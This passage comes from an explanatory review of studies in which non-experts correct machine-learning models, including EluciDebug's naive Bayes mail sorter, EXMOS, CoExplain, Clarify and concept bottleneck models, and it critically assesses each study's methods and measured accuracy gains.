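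EluciDebug avoids this by simplifying the model. It starts with only the ten words that best distinguish the two folders, and uses more only if the user adds them. The 2011 sorter had about 6,000 words, and its users often couldn't decide which one to change. In tests before the trial, EluciDebug did no better with up to 50 words than with ten.

Users also need to be able to act on the explanation directly, undo bad changes, and see even small effects of their actions. The system should always honour their feedback, because people stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them, as other researchers had found with learning thermostats.

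EluciDebug looks like an ordinary mail program. When the user selects a message, one panel shows the words that affected the prediction, with stronger clues in larger type, and a chart of how many messages each folder holds. Another panel lists every word the sorter uses, with a bar for each folder. She can add or remove words there, or drag a bar up or down. If she types a new word, she sees how many messages contain it before she decides whether to add it. After each change, arrows mark where the sorter has become more or less confident, and messages that have switched folders get a grey background. She can undo as many changes as she likes.

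### What happens when the user drags a bar

EluciDebug uses a version of naive Bayes that counts every occurrence of a word, rather than just how many messages contain it. The probability of a word *w* in a folder *c* is

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

Here *F* is the number of times a word has occurred in that folder's messages, and the sums run over all the words the sorter uses. *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1 for each word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the Hockey folder would have a probability of zero there and would rule out Hockey for any message that contained it. The user raises a word's *p* by dragging up its bar.

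In a made-up example, a sorter uses ten words and has counted 40 occurrences of them in each folder. "Ice" has appeared twice in Hockey and never in Baseball, and "bat" has appeared four times in Baseball and never in Hockey. The bottom of the fraction is 10 + 40 = 50 for both folders.

| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 3/50 = 0.06 | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| bat | 1/50 = 0.02 | 5/50 = 0.10 |

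Suppose a message contains "ice" and "bat" once each and the two folders are the same size. The odds of Hockey are (0.06 × 0.02) / (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.6, a probability of 38%, so the message goes in Baseball. The user thinks "ice" should count for more and raises its *p* in Hockey from 1 to 9. Hockey's denominator rises to 58, so "ice" rises to 11/58 (0.19) and "bat" falls to 1/58 (0.017). The odds are now about 1.6, a probability of 62%, and the message moves to Hockey.

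But the ten probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1, so each of the other nine hockey words has lost about 14% of its probability. Another message might contain five of those words and no "ice", with odds of 2 to 1 for Hockey. After the change, its odds fall to 0.95 to 1 and the model moves it to Baseball, although the user did not adjust any of its words. The grey background is meant to reveal this kind of side effect, but she will only see it if such a message is on her screen.

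Ordinarily, her correction would also have less effect as more mail arrived. If Hockey grew to 400 counted words, 20 of them "ice", a *p* of 9 would give "ice" a probability of 0.07, not much more than the 0.05 it would have had without her correction. EluciDebug increases the imaginary occurrences along with the real ones, which keeps the probability at 0.19. This also preserves the effect of mistaken corrections.

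### The EluciDebug trial

The researchers recruited 77 students and local residents, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as possible on posts from hockey and baseball newsgroups. The sorter started with five labelled messages in each folder, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled ones to work with.

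As with AutoCoder, the main outcome was F1, which combines precision and recall. For the Hockey folder, precision is the share of messages in the folder that belong there, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that are in the folder.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, for example, F1 is about 0.85.

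| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1, sorter's own word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with EluciDebug added an average of 34.5 words to the word list, adjusted 18.3 and removed 8.2, including most of the original ten. Each label or edit they made improved F1 about twice as much as a label did in the other group. They didn't find the task more work than the other group did, and they rated their version slightly more helpful.

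The difference between 0.85 and 0.77 is an improvement in a working model, but it overstates the benefit of editing explanations. The label-only sorter always used ten words chosen by the software, whereas the EluciDebug sorters ended up with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues had kept the list short to make the explanation readable, but the label-only group never saw an explanation, so the short list only limited what their sorter could learn.

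After the sessions, the researchers discarded the changes people had made to words and retrained each person's sorter with every word in the messages that person had labelled. The label-only group's sorters then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The average EluciDebug user's 47 labels alone produced a sorter about as good as the one she had spent half an hour editing. The researchers suggest that combining labels and edits may work best, but the trial didn't include a sorter that used every word and also accepted edits.

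Still, after the same number of actions, the label-only group never did better than the EluciDebug group, even with all the words. The labels that EluciDebug users did give were usually more useful, perhaps because the explanations helped them see which messages the sorter could learn most from. That matters when labelling is slow. The label-only group labelled about six hockey messages a minute, but nobody could label medical scans that fast.

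The paper doesn't say whether the F1 scores come from messages that participants hadn't seen, so it's unclear how well the sorters would have handled new mail.

The gain in understanding may be partly due to a list of the important words that only EluciDebug users were given for the test. All participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, which they were told were all the software had learned from. They then had to say how it would classify 12 others and why. Most of the EluciDebug users' advantage came from words with no obvious connection to either sport (6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8 for the other participants), and they could have read many of those words off the list.

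Both groups mostly failed to understand that the sorter also favours the larger folder. The EluciDebug group scored 1.8 out of 8 on this and the other group 0.6, although EluciDebug displayed a chart of folder sizes the whole time. Across both groups, people who understood the sorter better tended to end up with a better one, but the correlation was weak (0.28). An earlier study found a similar link when human tutors explained the system.

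### Deleting words

The crowd workers who improved the religion classifier in the 2016 LIME experiment only deleted words, which is simpler than deciding how far to drag a word's bar. They could easily spot words to delete, because the names of people who had posted clearly have nothing to do with religion. The names were also useless as clues on the web pages used for testing, so removing them did little harm there.

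Other classifiers rely on words that are harder to judge. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) uses experiments with people and computer simulations to study how users choose features for a sentiment classifier, which decides whether a text is positive or negative. On average, users' changes didn't improve the classifier and may have made it worse on new text because of overfitting.

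Suppose a user tries ten changes, none of which affects her classifier's accuracy on texts in general. By chance, five of them each fix one of the texts on her screen, and the other five each spoil one. She keeps the first five and undoes the rest. Her classifier now gets five more of those texts right, but it is no better on anything else. Being able to undo changes is useful, but here it helps her fit the classifier to the texts on her screen.

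A user can also delete a good clue that looks wrong, such as "problems" in the car-product reviews that Qu and colleagues studied. This risk was small with people's names in the LIME experiment, but many words in a sentiment classifier are, like "problems", good clues that look wrong.

### Asking for labels and showing reasons

In active learning, the model chooses which cases to ask a person about, so that she has fewer to label. CAIPI also works this way. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai and colleagues, 2020) compared three versions of the process. In the first, people labeled cases without seeing the model's prediction. In the second, they saw the prediction before labeling, and in the third they also saw an explanation of it.

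The explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and led them to give richer feedback. But they also took more mental effort, and people's answers moved towards the model's predictions. This anchoring is a particular problem in active learning, where people usually answer questions about cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain. The model learns less from an answer that leans towards its own prediction.

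The study also examined what the model had learned, but its main reported benefits concern trust and feedback. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) hypothesizes that people who know little about the task and people with no experience of AI would benefit most, while people who don't enjoy thinking hard would have a worse experience. These predictions are largely about trust, satisfaction and effort, so the labels might be no better even if all of them came true.

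*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers, that set aside the question of accuracy. In the first, 132 of the 180 said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants imagined that they were sorting their boss's mail and looked at 20 messages that a model had labelled as hockey or baseball. Some saw the three most influential words in each message highlighted. Some could correct the label, some could name three words that the model should use, and some could do neither.

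The model never learned from participants' feedback, though they expected it to after the last message. The researchers wanted to know how people felt about explaining and correcting, whether or not a correction worked.

In the first experiment, the model was right about 75% of the time. Being able to give feedback made people less frustrated and more trusting, while seeing explanations made them more frustrated and less trusting. The worst combination was an explanation with no way to respond to it. In the second experiment, the model was about 95% accurate and people were less frustrated, but they trusted it less if they had to suggest words without seeing which ones it used. This is a good reason to offer explanations and corrections together, even apart from any effect on accuracy.

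Participants generally expected the model to improve, even if they hadn't been able to give it feedback. Those who had given detailed feedback expected more improvement.

### Editing the data behind the explanation

Many models don't have a list of weights that a lay user could sensibly edit. A random forest, for example, combines the predictions of many decision trees. But users can still change the data such a model learns from. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let healthcare workers change the training data of a random forest that predicts diabetes. They could drop a measurement, exclude patients outside a certain range, or have the software correct problems such as extreme values. After each change, the software retrained the model and updated the explanations.

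The data covered 768 women and had many zeros that probably stood for missing measurements. A nurse might well notice this without knowing anything about random forests.

The main study had 70 participants, including nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetes care. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe such people as having no machine-learning background but don't report what each participant knew about it. One group saw explanations of the data, such as how each measurement was distributed. Another saw explanations of the model, such as which measurements mattered most. The remaining 18 saw both. Everyone had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from its initial 80%.

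Sixteen of the 18 people who saw both kinds of explanation succeeded, and their final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. The paper reports that 59% succeeded with explanations of the data alone and 40% with explanations of the model alone. These percentages don't fit the stated group sizes of 25 and 27 but would fit if the sizes were swapped, so the paper seems to have switched either the percentages or the sizes. The difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

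Participants could see the test accuracy after every change, and the researchers told them to finish with whichever version scored highest. Choosing a version by its test score makes that score weak evidence of how well the model would do with new patients.

Those who finished in the group with both kinds of explanation may also have been more persistent, if its busier screen made more people give up. Of the 92 people recruited, the researchers excluded 22 for not finishing the survey or the task, and this group ended up the smallest. Its members also reported the heaviest workload. All three groups saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with the same controls and no explanation.

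The explanations made no significant difference to understanding or trust. Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why the model explanations were less useful on their own. Sixteen found these explanations insufficient or couldn't see what to do with them. One participant could see that the accuracy had gone up but not why. Participants already had their own views about which measurements mattered in diabetes, and a list of those that mattered most to the model's predictions didn't help them find a fault in the data. Most of those who saw only model explanations also worried about making the predictions worse, and some wanted colleagues to check their changes.

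### Tidying up photographs of dogs

Such checks might have helped in *Understanding Interactive and Explainable Feedback for Supporting Non-Experts with Data Preparation* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2020). In that study, 31 novices added and deleted training photographs for a network that distinguished bulldogs, Yorkshire terriers and Labradors. They had 30 minutes and could retrain the network up to three times. The researchers had turned away applicants who had studied machine learning.

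One group of participants got feedback on their own network, including red borders around photographs it had misclassified. A second group got explanations, including a heat map and a table of the likeliest labels for each photograph. A third group got both, and a fourth had only the basic controls. Average accuracy rose significantly in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. But each group had only seven or eight people, so only a large difference was likely to show.

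The explanations were also unsound by the standards of explanatory debugging, because they described the wrong model. The heat map and the table came from a separate network that participants weren't training, since drawing a heat map took almost a minute. People in the group with every feature often ignored them because of this mismatch. But among people without the other feedback, six of eight said they relied on the table most. One deleted any photograph where the table showed a confidence below 60%, so her network's training data depended on the output of a network she couldn't change.

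Eight of the 15 people who saw red borders deleted the marked photographs almost immediately, without asking why the network had got them wrong. Participants also tended to remove pictures that included a person or another breed, and preferred new ones that showed a single dog's face from the front. A network trained on the resulting set may perform poorly on ordinary snapshots.

This tidying could raise scores on one of the two accuracy measures, which used a random tenth of each participant's own photographs. If she had thrown out all the difficult ones, the test became easier too. On this measure, accuracy rose by an average of 32% to 37%, depending on the group. On 15 photographs that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, it rose by only 16% to 19%. Accuracy therefore still improved on pictures participants hadn't selected, but with only 15 of them, getting one more right adds almost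 7 percentage points.

People with explanations also learned more about preparing data. Their scores on questions about how much training data a model needs, and how varied it should be, rose significantly, while the scores of people without explanations didn't. But their networks weren't significantly better.

### Rewriting a decision tree

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people edit a whole set of rules instead of word weights or training data. Their program, CoExplain, presents a small neural network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. One branch might predict a high price for a house with a large living area and a good building grade. The software builds the tree to imitate the network, and in the trial their predictions matched in about 97% of cases.

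When the user rewrites the tree, the software turns it back into a network. Each question becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for yes and one for no, with values close to 1 or 0. If a branch depends on two answers, *p* and *q*, the next neuron calculates

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1)$$

This is 1 if both answers are 1, and 0 otherwise. If several branches lead to the same prediction, the final layer adds their values, up to a maximum of 1. The new network therefore starts out following the user's flowchart, and the software can train it further on data.

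She can ask the software to adjust only her cut-off values, such as how large a large living area is, or to reorganize the whole flowchart. In the second case, training makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L = \text{Data} + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{Predictions} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Structure}$$

The first term measures errors on the training data. The others measure how much the new tree differs from hers in its predictions and structure. She sets the two weights with sliders, so she decides how strongly to enforce her correction. In the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, an engineer had to make that choice.

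The main trial had 43 university students from 18 subjects, including some from computing, so not all were lay users. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 edited it by hand and 14 used CoExplain. The 14 who edited by hand appear to have also taken part in an earlier exploratory study, where they explained their thinking as they worked. That could account for some of the difference between the groups.

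All participants worked on three tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split the data for each task, by sex for income and heart disease and by age for houses. They trained the original network on one part and derived a guideline rule from the other. Participants received the guideline as background knowledge, so what they knew conflicted with what the network had learned.

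| | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the tree into the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the data the network was built for, while editing with CoExplain lowered it by 9. On the guideline's data, both editing groups did better than the readers, although the overall difference between the three groups wasn't statistically significant. Whether the edits count as corrections depends on where the model will be used. The edited heart-disease model might suit a clinic whose patients resemble those in the guideline's data, but it would make more mistakes than before on patients like those in the original data.

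The trial also can't show how much participants' own edits contributed, because they had received a rule derived from the guideline data and no group used that rule unedited. In the exploratory study, most people preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline was more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Participants also had trouble choosing cut-offs, such as what blood pressure should count as worrying, and wanted the software to suggest some.

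In the detailed record of one CoExplain user, every gain in accuracy after her first income tree came from the software. Her first tree was right for 66.0% of the training data, and the software raised this to 71.8%. She accepted its version and made some changes, which lowered the figure to 68.6%. The software brought it back to 71.9%, her next changes took it to 71.8%, and a final round of suggestions raised it to 73.8%. Across the group, people accepted about 90% of the software's edits. They may have agreed with the edits or just found it easier to accept them.

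Editors were much better at predicting what the model would do. On heart disease, people who edited by hand anticipated 89% of its answers before they saw the explanation, compared with 61% for people who only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way people remember things they have produced themselves. But however well the readers understood the explanation, they had a harder task, because they were predicting a network that contradicted their guideline, while the editors were predicting rules they had just written.

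Chen and colleagues also simulated labelling with a program that followed the guideline. For heart disease, it needed to label 148 cases before retraining matched CoExplain. At 6.6 seconds each, that would take a person about 16 minutes, while CoExplain users spent a little over three minutes editing. However, the program made no mistakes, and somebody had already written the relevant knowledge into a rule for the CoExplain users.

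### Why the results differ

How well a user can predict the effect of an edit depends largely on the kind of model. With naive Bayes or a small decision tree, she can change a specific part of the model and calculate the effect. With a random forest or an image network, she changes the data instead, and the effect depends on how the model learns from the rest of the data. For example, removing a photo of an unusual Labrador looks like the same kind of edit as removing a blurry one, but it might remove the only example of its kind.

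Edits also seem to help most when labels are scarce. Someone who knows what "ice" means can add a lot to a sorter trained on ten messages. After a few hundred, the sorter can learn most of what she could have added from the messages themselves, along with many clues she wouldn't have thought of. This is probably why the label-only group overtook the EluciDebug group once the label-only sorter could use every word. Editing might stay useful for much longer when an expert can label only a few scans an hour.

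Users can repair a bad edit more easily when they see its side effects, but only for the cases they are shown. EluciDebug marked every message that had switched folders, so a user could see that boosting "ice" had moved some other hockey messages to the wrong folder. In the dog study, people changed many photographs before each of their three training runs and couldn't tell which change had helped. Several credited the clear faces they had added, although removing wrongly labelled dogs may have mattered more. EXMOS users got a new score after every change, but that made it easier to choose a model that suited only the test patients.

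Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what researchers chose to measure. The LIME workers' deletions helped the model on a different kind of text, while Wu and colleagues found no average gain from feature selection. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants could feel better about a model that hadn't changed. In the Editable XAI trial, the same edits made a model roughly 20 percentage points better or worse, depending on which half of the data the researchers tested it on.

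## Experiments with corrections by concept or in plain language

When people edit word weights or training photographs, they have to translate what they know into a form the model can use. A birdwatcher who suspects that a model is relying on the water in pictures would find it easier to say so. The software would then have to work out which pictures she means and change the model accordingly.

### Completing a sentence

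*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets users correct image classifiers in plain language. It shows the user pictures from one class at a time, with those the model got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user compares the two sides and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." If the waterbirds on the right are all standing among trees, she might write "trees".

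To find the pictures she means, the tool uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers. The similarity between an image *I* and a phrase *T* is

$$\text{sim}(I, T) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I \rVert \, \lVert e_T \rVert}$$

where the two *e*'s are the lists of numbers for the image and the phrase. The tool treats every picture above a certain similarity as containing what she described, and shows her the pictures on each side of that threshold. She can then see whether CLIP has understood her, and try "forest" if "trees" picks out the wrong pictures.

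She also sees an error score, which measures how well the phrase separates the model's mistakes from its correct answers:

$$\text{Error score} = 2 \times (A - 0.5)$$

Here *A* is the average of the share of wrong pictures that the phrase catches and the share of right pictures that it leaves out. If "trees" catches 16 of 20 wrong pictures and leaves out 72 of 80 right ones, *A* is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 and the score is 0.7. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

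The software then splits the training pictures in that class the same way and retrains the model's last layer to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \max\big(L(D_{\text{with}}),\; L(D_{\text{without}})\big)$$

The two terms are the model's average loss on training pictures that match the phrase and its average loss on those that don't. Only the larger one counts, so the model can't make up for failing on one group by doing very well on the other.

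Suppose 95 of 100 waterbird pictures show the bird on water and 5 show it among trees. Suppose also that a model that relies on the background has a loss of 0.05 on the water pictures and 3 on the tree pictures, while a model that relies on the bird has a loss of 0.3 on both. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is 0.20 for the background model and 0.30 for the bird model, so it selects the background model. Clarify compares their losses on the tree pictures, which are 3 and 0.3, and selects the bird model. But the bird model has a higher loss on the 95 water pictures, so this correction can lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

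Users of Clarify don't have to notice the model's mistakes, which is one of their hardest jobs, because Clarify already has the right labels for the pictures it shows. They only have to suggest what the mistakes have in common.

### How well the phrases worked

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people through Prolific. They call the participants non-experts, but all had some programming experience, so they weren't strictly lay users. After a short tutorial, the participants worked with two models. One classified birds in the Waterbirds dataset as waterbirds or landbirds, and the other judged whether celebrities in the CelebA dataset had blond hair. The CelebA model had learned to associate hair colour with gender.

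The main outcome was worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Waterbirds has four such groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The researchers retrained a model with every phrase and kept each person's best result:

| | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Hair: worst group | Hair: average |
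|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of 26 participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% |

People's descriptions improved the models on their hardest cases. For birds, though, accuracy in the worst group rose by a mean of about 6 percentage points while average accuracy fell by 12. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model has to classify ducks in forests. The results also varied, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so some participants' best phrases probably did no more for the worst group than standard training did.

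The gain for hair colour is much larger, and average accuracy fell by only 2 points, but not all of the gain came from the participants' insight. Giving the two classes equal weight in training, which requires no feedback, already raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.1% to 65.8%.

The phrases give another reason for caution, because the ones that produced people's best hair models included "men", which names the fault, but also "curls", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". The best results clustered tightly around 84%, so even these phrases must have led to models far better than the standard one. Some of them may have picked out blond men indirectly, but the retraining method may also improve the model with almost any phrase. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random phrases, which would have settled this.

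Choosing each person's best result also makes the tool look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers needed to know which groups the pictures belonged to, and an ordinary user wouldn't know that. She would have to rely on the error score, and the phrase with the highest score often isn't the one that produces the best model. "Men" had the highest error score for at least eight participants but produced the best hair model for only two.

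Some people wrote phrases, such as "birds", that were too general or that described the class instead of the fault. Others found only very obvious differences, such as a large object in the picture. One participant said it was clear that the task was to find the AI's weakness, "but finding that weakness was hard". Yet participants also noticed that the hair model tended to miss people with dirty-blond or bleached hair, as well as blond men, which the researchers hadn't known.

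The benefit also depends on the model being corrected. With a larger version of CLIP, standard training already reached 79.5% accuracy on the worst group of birds, and one of the researchers, using Clarify, raised this only to 81.8%. On the hair pictures, the same change in training raised accuracy on the worst group from 25.7% to 88.8%. The researchers didn't test the participants' phrases on the larger model.

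### Could software find the faults itself?

A program that can score any phrase could also try thousands of phrases and keep the best, without asking a user. A 2023 method called Bias-to-Text works roughly this way. It writes captions for the pictures that a model got wrong, extracts keywords from the captions, and ranks each keyword by how much more closely it matches those pictures than the ones the model got right.

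Lee and colleagues compared it with Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. The researchers wrote the phrases themselves, so the results don't show what lay users would find. They identified 31 faults. In one, the model recognized sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars.

After retraining with the researchers' phrases, accuracy on the difficult pictures rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. With the top Bias-to-Text keyword for each class, accuracy on the pictures the keywords picked out fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. These pictures were easier to begin with, as the higher starting accuracy shows, so the automatic keywords were worse at locating the fault. For bighorn sheep, the top keyword was "goat", which describes the animal, while the researchers had written "rocky hillside". Another keyword, "baby shower", applied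 to only 3 of the 50 bakery pictures.

This comparison favours the human side. It covers only classes where the researchers had already found a fault, and it uses only the first keyword on each list. The researchers also chose their phrases by looking at the same pictures they later used to measure the improvement, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

The researchers also had help from software, which narrowed the 1,000 classes to 100 and suggested ten keywords for each. They consider such suggestions a useful starting point for people, which seems the more sensible division of labour. Newer captioning models may well suggest better phrases than the 2023 method did, and a program doesn't get tired as a volunteer does. But someone still has to decide whether a pattern is a fault and how much average accuracy to give up to correct it. Those decisions are easier for a person who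 will use the model than for the program that ranks the keywords.

### Models that show their concepts

Clarify lets a user name any idea, but she has to think of it herself, whereas a concept bottleneck model gives her a fixed list. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a neural network into two parts. The first estimates a set of concepts chosen by people, such as wing colour or beak shape, from a picture. The second predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, the user can change it and immediately see a new prediction.

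In an invented example, the second part distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows like this:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Savannah})}{P(\text{Le Conte's})} = -1 + 3 \times \text{striped chest} - 2 \times \text{warm-coloured eyebrow}$$

Each concept is 1 if the model detects it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model overlooks a bird's striped chest and correctly finds no warm-coloured eyebrow. The sum is then −1, and the probability of a Savannah sparrow is 27%. If the user changes "striped chest" to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%. The user can make this correction by seeing the stripes, without knowing which sparrow has them.

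This corrects only that prediction, not the model.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea with a program that looked up the true concepts. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Accuracy on 200 bird species also improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of concepts. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because they rest on the assumptions that people never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

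A true correction can even make the answer worse. When the researchers trained both parts of the X-ray model together with too little weight on getting the concepts right, its "bone spur" concept no longer quite matched what radiologists mean by the term. Replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values then slightly increased its error.

Researchers still often use "human intervention" to describe tests without any humans. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), software adds a concept typical of the correct class to a picture's caption, which raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often gets wrong. But the software must already know the right answer to choose the concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the dataset's labels to correct bird concepts, which raises accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% but makes about one in ten of the previously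 correct predictions wrong.

Less reliable corrections help less. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) simulates several sources of corrections in an artificial task about robots. A standard concept bottleneck model starts at 84.5% accuracy. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raises this to 91.8% if the source is perfect and to 88.6% if it is a simulated expert, but lowers it to 83.9% if the source is a language model. When the simulated expert corrects every uncertain concept, accuracy is 86.0%, lower than when it corrects at most one.

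### People correcting concepts

Real people don't correct concepts as thoroughly as these programs do. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards from a picture. Most were university staff or students, and none were professional players. The paper treats them as lay people, but some had experience of computer science. Half of them could use sliders to adjust concepts, such as the total value of their cards, but only 23 of those 52 did.

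Players chose the model's recommended move 87% of the time when they had adjusted something and 77% of the time when they hadn't. Furby and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but a player who moves a slider until the model recommends the move she already wanted also counts as agreeing with it. Players who used the sliders also had more chances to agree, because matching either the original recommendation or a later one counted. They didn't play significantly more accurately than other people.

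A second study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions with the help of a model that was right about seven of them. Seven of the 12 adjusted concepts, and in this study they agreed with the model on 66% of the pictures where they did so, compared with 82% otherwise. The paper suggests that adjusting concepts stopped people from trusting the model too much, but doctors may have adjusted concepts when they already disagreed with it. The two groups of doctors were about equally accurate, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

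The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis. Koh and colleagues found the same problem with their X-ray model. A model can identify the same things in a picture as the user and still reach a different conclusion from them.

Sliders are also an awkward way to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and uses switches instead in two much larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people had to tell two kinds of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". The paper doesn't report what the participants knew about machine learning. Each person judged ten items, of which the model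 got eight right.

| What people saw | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. People who could change the concepts did almost no better than people who could only see them.

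About a third of the people who had switches never used them. The others used them sensibly but missed many of the model's mistakes. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%.

People were right on 88% of the sparrow pictures where they changed at least one concept and on 79% of those where they changed none. The switches may not have caused this difference, since people may have used them mostly on birds whose markings were easy to see. There was no such difference for emails. When Bogani and colleagues left out everyone who never used a switch, the remaining sparrow group scored 86%, significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. But the people left in may have been more careful. The researchers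 doubt that this fully explains the result, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. However, care may well help more in judging a bird's chest than an email's tone.

They conclude that changeable concepts help most when the task is unfamiliar and the concepts are easy to see. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in both respects, so it isn't clear which matters.

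### Showing and telling

A spoken correction can also change the rules a program follows from then on. Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, let soccer players teach tactics to a computer. The player wears a headset that shows virtual teammates and opponents on a real lawn. She demonstrates a move and explains it aloud, for example that she is running to the side to lure a defender away. A language model that can also interpret images turns the demonstration and explanation into a program.

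The user sees a flowchart of the program's decisions, not its code, and then watches an avatar carry them out in slightly different situations while it explains what it is doing. To correct the program, she points to a place on the field or a box in the flowchart and says what should change. A language model then rewrites the program.

The 20 participants had all played competitively and, according to the paper, had no programming background. Each recorded two demonstrations and could give up to two rounds of feedback, though most gave one. The researchers measured correctness and completeness. Correctness was the participant's own score for the avatar's performance, based on a list of requirements such as passing to a teammate. Completeness was the share of boxes and arrows in the participant's flowchart that also appeared in the program's.

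Before feedback, the programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. Feedback raised completeness by an average of 16.7 percentage points among the 12 people included in that comparison, a statistically significant increase. Correctness rose by 6.9 points among 18 people, but that increase was not statistically significant.

Even the gain in completeness is uncertain. Participants drew their own flowcharts after seeing both versions of the program's flowchart, so the corrected version may have influenced what they drew. The measure also doesn't penalize unnecessary steps. No program was rewritten without feedback for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the language model a second attempt.

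Seven of the 20 participants saw no improvement on either measure. Four of their programs got stuck waiting for something that never happened, and the system couldn't show the player what the program was waiting for. Two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, which the system's set of movements didn't allow. In two cases the language model deleted parts of the tactic because it no longer had the original recordings. One player finished her feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short at that point.

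Players who explained more got better programs. Of the ten whose first programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had said what each action was for, and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. The system often failed to infer what players showed in their movements but didn't say. In the luring exercise, one player stayed close to a teammate but mentioned only moving to the side, and the program treated any spot on that side as acceptable, even one far from the ball.

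Users may be able to correct a mail filter or a social media feed with plain language alone. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared labeling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model as ways for 37 non-programmers to build their own moderation filters. Prompting performed best, although participants preferred to start with different methods in different situations.

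All three methods became difficult when people tried to refine a filter they already had. Some participants who were stuck on a prompt began adding examples to it or rewriting it as a list of rules.

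## Experiments on training the user

Someone who gets stuck while correcting a model may need a better interface, or may need to know more. Many of the studies so far included a short tutorial, but usually gave everyone the same one, so the results don't show what effect the tutorial had. To find out, researchers have to teach different people different things and compare how well they correct the model.

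### Explaining a music recommender

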